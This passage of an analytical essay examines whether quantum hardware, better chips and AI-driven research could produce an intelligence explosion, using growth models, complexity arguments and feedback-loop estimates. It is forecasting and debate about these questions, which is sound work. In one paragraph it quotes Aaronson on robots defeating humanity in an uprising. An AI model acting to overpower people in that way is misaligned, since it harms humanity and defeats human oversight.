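Extra computing power can still change which algorithms people use. In a follow-up report, Sevilla asks whether quantum hardware would make practical some "dormant" AI methods that take too much computation today. Similarly, neural networks had existed for decades before graphics chips made large ones practical. Sevilla's candidate is a family of probabilistic models that need random samples from a Boltzmann distribution, in which lower-energy states are more likely. Quantum computers might produce these samples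 faster, but Sevilla gives no reason to think the revived models would be better than today's transformers.

Sevilla and Moreno also worried that, with plentiful computation, developers might find AI designs by brute-force search instead of working them out from principles. People would then understand the resulting systems less well.

### The indirect route through materials and chips

Quantum computers might speed up AI indirectly, by helping engineers design better chips. If they simulated materials accurately, engineers might find better transistors, memory or cooling, and the resulting chips would run every part of an AI system faster. This would avoid the problem with the 30 per cent, because the neural network itself would run faster.

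Sevilla raised the possibility in 2019 and asked how much computing power it might yield and whether there were easier ways to improve hardware, but gave no estimate. He also reported a reason for caution, which was that the nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler thought ordinary simulation was already good enough for designing molecular machines. But Drexler was discussing mechanical parts and explicitly excluded electronic technologies. Transistors depend on the behaviour of electrons, so chips are a better candidate than mechanical parts.

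Chip designers and chemists often need to know a material's lowest-energy state, where the quantum advantage is less certain. Simulation can also test a material only after someone has proposed it. Finding a good one among millions of candidates is a search problem, and a factory then has to make it cheaply and reliably. Quantum simulation also competes with ordinary simulation, AI models and laboratory work.

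As a rough calculation, suppose simulating materials takes 10 per cent of the time needed to develop a new generation of chips, and quantum computers reduce that to zero. Chip development is then 1.11 times as fast, and performance per dollar improves by a factor of about 1.56 a year instead of 1.49. If everything else continues as before, training compute grows about 5.2-fold a year instead of fivefold, and a 1,000-fold increase arrives six weeks sooner.

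The 10 per cent is a guess, and a simulation could do more than save time if it led to a material that nobody would otherwise have found. If quantum computers instead doubled the pace of chip progress, fitting two years of improvement into each year, performance per dollar would rise 2.2-fold a year and training compute about 7.5-fold. The 1,000-fold increase would then take 3.4 years instead of 4.3, saving about ten months. After ten years at the doubled pace, performance per dollar would be about 54 times what it would be on the present trend.

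## Whether complexity rules out a hardware-driven intelligence explosion

Better chips start a feedback loop if AI does part of the research that produces them. The chips can run more AI researchers, or faster ones, which then help design the next chips. The loop leads to an intelligence explosion only if each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Several writers have used complexity theory to argue that this won't happen.

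### Naam's model of self-improvement

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the science-fiction author Ramez Naam argues that self-improvement would fizzle out because most interesting problems get harder faster than linearly. His main example is computational chemistry. Computing power per dollar has grown trillions-fold since the 1950s, but exact models are still infeasible for systems with more than a few electrons, and even the fastest approximations take about n² steps. If designing minds were an n² problem too, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 40 per cent more intelligent than itself. The next gain would be 19 per cent, and later ones would be smaller still.

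Naam explained the model in a follow-up post, which *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes. An AI's intelligence level, L, measures its ability to do AI research, and an AI at level 1 can create one at level 2. If difficulty grows with the square of the level, level 2 is four times as hard to create as level 1. An AI at level L does L times as much research as one at level 1, so it can manage a difficulty of 4L and create a successor at level 2√L.

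The levels are therefore 1, 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and so on. They approach 4 but never pass it, because 2√4 is 4. The gains of 40 and 19 per cent are the steps from 2 to 2.83 and from 2.83 to 3.36.

In an earlier version of his post, Naam gave a more pessimistic figure, in which an AI at level 2 could design a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. This figure assumes that a team at level 1 can create only another level 1, so an AI at level 2 can create one at √2, or 1.41, which is about 70 per cent of 2. That assumption contradicts his own example, in which the team had just built an AI at level 2. *Complexity no Bar to AI* also points out that the AI could copy itself, producing an equally intelligent successor with almost no effort.

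If the difficulty of level L is L^k, the successor's level is 2 × L^(1/k), and the ceiling for k above 1 is 2^(k/(k−1)). The ceiling is 2.8 for k = 3, 4 for k = 2 and 8 for k = 1.5. For k = 1.1 it is 2,048, and the AI would pass level 100 within ten generations. Naam concludes that there is no takeoff unless the difficulty is linear or very close to it, but values of k very close to 1 can still allow enormous gains.

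Nobody has measured k. The n² in Naam's chemistry example describes how running time grows with the size of a molecule, whereas k describes how much more research it takes to build a better researcher. No theorem in complexity theory connects the two. In an early reply to Naam, *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, Hertling (2014) compares the question to the Drake equation for extraterrestrial life, whose answer depends on several quantities that nobody knows well.

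### What changes when research accumulates

In Naam's model, every generation of AI has to redo all the research. An AI at level 4 spends all its effort rediscovering how to build an AI at level 4. Developers do repeat some work, since they usually train a new model from scratch, but they don't have to reinvent the methods.

Suppose instead that L^k is the total amount of research needed to reach level L, and that each generation starts from what earlier ones found out. Raising the level by a small amount dL then takes about k × L^(k−1) × dL of new research. If an AI at level L does research at a rate proportional to L, the level rises at a rate of

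dL/dt ∝ L / L^(k−1) = L^(2−k).

In the model, growth is explosive when k is below 1, and L becomes infinite within a finite time. When k is 1, growth is exponential. When k is above 1, growth is slower than exponential but has no ceiling. With quadratic difficulty, L rises by the same amount every year, and with cubic difficulty, it rises as the square root of time.

Computing power may grow as well, because the AI designs better chips or earns the money to buy more of them. If computing power is proportional to L, and research output is proportional to both the level and the computing power, then output grows as L². The equation becomes

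dL/dt ∝ L^(3−k),

and the threshold for explosive growth moves from k = 1 to k = 2. At k = 2, the case in which Naam's model stalls at level 4, growth is exponential. The table compares the three models for quadratic difficulty, with each set to go from level 1 to level 2 in the first generation.

| Generation | Every generation starts again | Research accumulates | Research accumulates and computing power grows with L |
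|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.83 | 3.16 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.36 | 4.41 | 8 |
| 5 | 3.83 | 7.06 | 32 |
| 10 | 4.00 | 14.0 | 1,024 |

Naam wrote that his curves already include the benefit of hardware the AI designs for itself. In that case, k has to be the difficulty that remains after those gains, so the chemistry example is an even poorer guide to the value of k.

Naam also thought it "not at all unlikely" that the difficulty grows exponentially, which would be a much stronger obstacle. If reaching level L takes research proportional to e^L, then L rises only about as fast as the logarithm of time, even when research accumulates and computing power grows in proportion to L.

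Whether growth looks exponential depends on the scale, however. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gives the example of chess programs. Their Elo ratings have risen roughly linearly, but a rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, so the odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially. Naam's definition avoids this ambiguity because it measures intelligence by research output. Showing that difficulty grows exponentially on that scale would require evidence of how much research it takes to raise research output, which the exponential running time of a method for the travelling-salesman problem does not provide.

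### The complexity argument, premise by premise

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen wrote *Complexity no Bar to AI* in reply to Naam and others, and began by spelling out the unstated steps in their arguments.

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve belong to hard classes, such as the NP-complete problems.
2. An agent can solve tasks of this kind only when they are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals.
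4. Solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly larger reward.
5. Slightly larger rewards make little difference in the long run.

If all five premises are true, even the best AI will have only small effects. Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows but thinks each premise is questionable or false.

Critics of the claim that most tasks are hard usually reply that the proofs concern worst cases and exact answers. Gwern adds that people often change the task to make it easier. A self-driving car can use laser sensors that would distract a human driver, and a warehouse owner can paint lines on the floor for robots to follow. Gwern gives examples even from cryptography, where designers choose problems because they are hard, but spies still get in by stealing keys or tampering with devices. A defender of the complexity argument can answer that someone has to find a workaround for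 each task. Some steps in chip development may not have one.

Gwern objects to "only slightly larger" because two agents can face the same growth in difficulty and still differ by orders of magnitude if one has better code, specialised chips or more machines. In Naam's model, every generation has the same amount of computation, but if each doubling of intelligence takes more computation than the last, an AI can get more, at least until it reaches a physical or financial limit.

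This objection is much weaker for tasks that need exhaustive search, where a million times more computing power lets a search handle only about twenty more variables. Resources can also run short. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that self-improving AI would keep accelerating, and *Summary: Against the singularity hypothesis* lists bottlenecks and physical constraints among the reasons. Any essential component that can't improve quickly holds back the rest, and fitting more transistors into the same space gets more expensive and physically harder.

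Gwern argues that small advantages can bring large rewards in competition. The best chess program of 2016 had an expected score of 94 per cent against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. Ignoring draws, that gives it a 99.8 per cent chance of winning a five-game match. Small advantages can also compound over time, as an extra 1 per cent a year does for an investor. Human brains have about 113 times as many neurons as cats' brains, and although Gwern thinks the returns to each added neuron diminished, humans have changed the whole planet.

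These examples show that a small advantage can have large consequences, which is enough to refute the argument that AI will hardly matter, but they are weaker evidence for an explosion. A slightly better chess player wins more games, but a slightly better chip designer doesn't necessarily produce the next chip much sooner. Gains accelerate only if each one speeds up research by more than the difficulty rises for the next one, and k was meant to measure whether this happens.

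Gwern also notes that billions of copies of a human-level AI would transform society even if none of them could solve larger problems than people can. This is plausible and doesn't require an intelligence explosion. Gwern ends the essay by calling for a more detailed analysis that links computing resources to abilities and then to real-world outcomes.

### The argument that an explosion needs hypercomputation

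Some philosophers of science argue that quantum computers cannot bring about superintelligence. In their view, a quantum-driven explosion would require a machine that can compute things no ordinary computer could compute even with unlimited time and memory, and that can also solve NP-complete problems efficiently. A quantum computer can't do the first and probably can't do the second.

Hypercomputation means computing what no ordinary computer can. The standard example of a task that ordinary computers can't do is the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a program H could always decide this. A programmer could then write another program that uses H to check whether it will itself stop, and then does the opposite of H's answer. H would be wrong about that program, so no such H exists.

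Proposals for hypercomputers generally need something infinite, such as infinitely precise measurements or infinitely many steps in a finite time. These philosophers are right that quantum computers don't hypercompute. A qubit's amplitudes are continuous numbers with infinitely many digits, but Holevo's theorem rules out reading those digits, and an ordinary computer can in any case simulate a quantum one.

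An intelligence explosion doesn't require a machine that can decide the halting problem or solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time. I. J. Good's argument depends only on a machine that is better than people at designing machines. Engineers have designed every generation of computer chips so far without those abilities, and an AI that did the same work ten times faster wouldn't need them either. Ord calculates that a tenfold speedup of AI research would bring ten years of progress every year, even if progress never accelerated further.

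Aaronson similarly argued, in a passage that *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes, that robots could defeat humanity with imperfect rules of thumb, as long as these were better than the also imperfect ones people got from evolution. They wouldn't have to solve arbitrary NP problems in polynomial time. He added that a proof of P = NP might hasten a robot uprising but wouldn't guarantee one. Solving NP-complete problems efficiently is therefore neither necessary nor clearly sufficient for an intelligence explosion.

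Sceptics sometimes also cite the "no free lunch" theorems, published by David Wolpert and William Macready in the 1990s, which show that no search method does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. The theorems apply to human methods too, but people still solve ordinary problems much better than chance, because the problems that occur in practice are a tiny, highly patterned subset. An AI can be better than people at those problems without being better on average over all possible problems.

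A narrower version of the argument is sound. Quantum computers give large speedups only on certain tasks, so they are unlikely to provide a general speedup for AI. That conclusion doesn't depend on hypercomputation, and it doesn't apply to improvements in ordinary chips.

### Feedback through better chips and more factories

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) divides AI progress into three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves training methods and other software. In the chip-technology loop, AI does the research of companies such as Nvidia (chip design), TSMC (chip manufacturing) and ASML (chipmaking machines). In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build and run chip factories and the mines and transport that supply them. A hardware-driven explosion would rely mainly on better chips and more factories.

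| Loop | Main delay | Doublings of output per doubling of research or other input | Chance that the loop accelerates by itself | Room before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | 1.2 (range 0.4 to 3.6) | 50% | 10¹²-fold |
| Chip technology | Many months to produce a new stock of chips | About 5, from historical data | 65% | 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | About 1, or more if robots also improve | 80% | 10⁵-fold with energy captured on Earth |

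Davidson and colleagues stress that their estimates, which set aside human obstacles such as regulation and conflict, are very rough. They expect the software loop to start first because it is entirely virtual and has the shortest delays. They give the software and chip-technology loops together a 75 per cent chance of accelerating, and all three loops a 90 per cent chance. In their gradual scenario, growth begins at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and accelerates only once AI and robots are also building factories.

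The returns in the table can be compared with Naam's k because, if research accumulates, doubling total research raises output by 1/k doublings. The central estimate for software, 1.2 doublings, corresponds to a k of 0.83, just on the explosive side of the threshold. The range for k, 0.28 to 2.5, includes Naam's assumption of 2. For chip technology, five doublings correspond to a k of only 0.2.

The chip estimate is weaker evidence against Naam than it looks, because it uses a different measure of output. It counts arithmetic operations per dollar, which determine how many AI researchers a given budget can run but not how intelligent each one is. Davidson and colleagues also warn that the five doublings came from all the inputs to hardware research, including equipment. They say the figure would be lower for thinking alone, and also lower near physical limits.

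If the figure of five is right, each doubling of chip performance requires about 15 per cent more accumulated research than the one before. If doubling chip performance also doubles research output, each doubling takes only about 57 per cent as long as the last, and progress accelerates. Thorstad's side has evidence that faster hardware brings smaller gains than this. According to the *Summary*, Neil Thompson and colleagues found in 2022 that exponential hardware improvements led to linear gains in performance. If each doubling of chip performance added only a fixed amount to research output, the research required for each doubling would eventually grow faster than research output, and progress would slow down.

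Which case applies depends on how the extra chips are used. Running twice as many copies of a model could double the output of research that divides easily into separate tasks. Where research needs a more capable model, the fixed-amount case is more plausible, because prediction error falls slowly as training compute grows.

Naam's other argument against a takeoff is that companies already form such a loop. Intel uses tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, which then help design the next ones. The result has been Moore's law, with a roughly constant doubling time. This is good evidence that better design tools alone don't cause an explosion. But faster processors didn't make Intel's engineers think faster or give it many more of them, and an AI that did the engineers' work would remove that limit.

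### How long each round takes

In 1985 Ray Solomonoff described what might happen if AI took over the research behind Moore's law. If the first doubling of computer speed took two years, the next would take one year, because AI researchers running on the new machines would work twice as fast. The one after that would take six months, and so on. The doubling times add up to four years, at which point speed becomes infinite in this model.

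Ord shows that a result like this depends on the generation time, the time taken to go once round the loop. If the generation time never falls below some minimum, only a limited number of rounds fit into any period, so the model can't reach infinity however large each gain is. Growth can still be very fast. If new chips in Solomonoff's example always took at least six months, speed would eventually double every six months, and after ten years it would be about 65,000 times its starting value, compared with 32 times at the original pace.

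Chip technology has such a delay. Factories can begin printing a new design within weeks, but Davidson and colleagues estimate that replacing the existing stock of AI chips would take roughly a year. The next table uses a simple model with a new generation of chips every year. It assumes that each doubling of accumulated research doubles performance five times, and that the first year's research doubles performance once. In the second column, research continues at the same pace. In the third, faster chips speed up 60 per cent of the work, while experiments and factory trials, the other 40 per cent, take as long as before. In the last column, faster chips speed up all of the work.

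| Year | Constant research | Chips speed up 60% of research | Chips speed up all research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3.7 | 4.7 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 12 | 77 |
| 4 | 10 | 30 | about 500,000 |

The last column shows an explosion despite the yearly delay. By the fourth year, chips have made most of the million-fold improvement that Davidson and colleagues think physics allows. They expect only about a hundredfold improvement to be possible with the current kind of chip. If 40 per cent of the work stays at its old pace, chips improve thirtyfold instead, three times as much as without any feedback, and research can never run more than 2.5 times as fast as at the start. These figures show that the share of physical work can matter far more than the exact returns to research, but they are not forecasts.

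AI could reduce that share by replacing experiments with simulations and automating laboratories. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which progress in one field of research helps others and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, fully automating software research and 5 per cent of research elsewhere leads to infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks don't change the result if tasks are automated quickly enough. That condition is hard to meet in chip factories, because automating them requires new machines.

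Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, questions the assumption in standard growth models that research can go arbitrarily fast if enough researchers work on it at once. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity within ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements in several rounds. Two teams that make the same discovery are also hardly more useful than one.

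Trammell therefore adds to the model the technology for dividing research among many workers and combining their results. If this technology improves as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the usual forecasts hold. If it improves more slowly, the explosion takes longer, and if it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely. Historical returns to research can't be used to distinguish these cases, because there have never been enough researchers for the limit on dividing work to matter much. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time and measuring when extra agents stop helping.

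This objection applies more to building more chips than to making chips faster. More chips let more experiments run at once, but they don't shorten an experiment whose steps must follow one another. Faster chips do, if the experiment is a computation. An explosion driven by more factories would therefore reach Trammell's limit sooner than one driven by faster processors, although recent chip progress has come largely from doing more operations in parallel.

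### Whether better algorithms loosen the limits

AI has also begun to change the limits. The algorithms of October 2026 refuted several conjectures that people might have used to argue against an explosion, but most of the practical barriers remain. On a network of a billion points, the new shortest-path method saves at most 1 per cent, about as much as chip performance per dollar improves in nine days.

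A modest improvement to a common operation can speed up AI more than disproving a famous conjecture. If AI found a way to cut the arithmetic in training by 10 per cent, the gain would equal about three months of chip progress. Matrix multiplication has room for a larger saving. For square matrices with n = 10,000 rows, a method whose steps grew as n^2.25 would need about 1,000 times fewer steps than the schoolbook method if it had no extra overhead. The realistic gain is likely to be much smaller.

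Such gains are part of the software loop, which doesn't have to wait for factories. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown, and concludes that progress could accelerate even with a fixed amount of computing power. If so, an explosion might begin before better hardware made much difference. AI is also unusually well suited to discovering algorithms, because a computer can check a proof or time a program, whereas a new chip-making process has to be tested in a factory. Ord notes that much recent progress has relied on tasks with automatic checks, and that it may level off on tasks without them.

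Better algorithms could increase or reduce the advantage of quantum hardware. AI can't beat the quadratic limit on quantum speedups for unstructured search, but it might find a larger speedup for a problem with structure. It might also find a classical algorithm that removes a quantum advantage, as Tang did, and existing computers could run that algorithm immediately.
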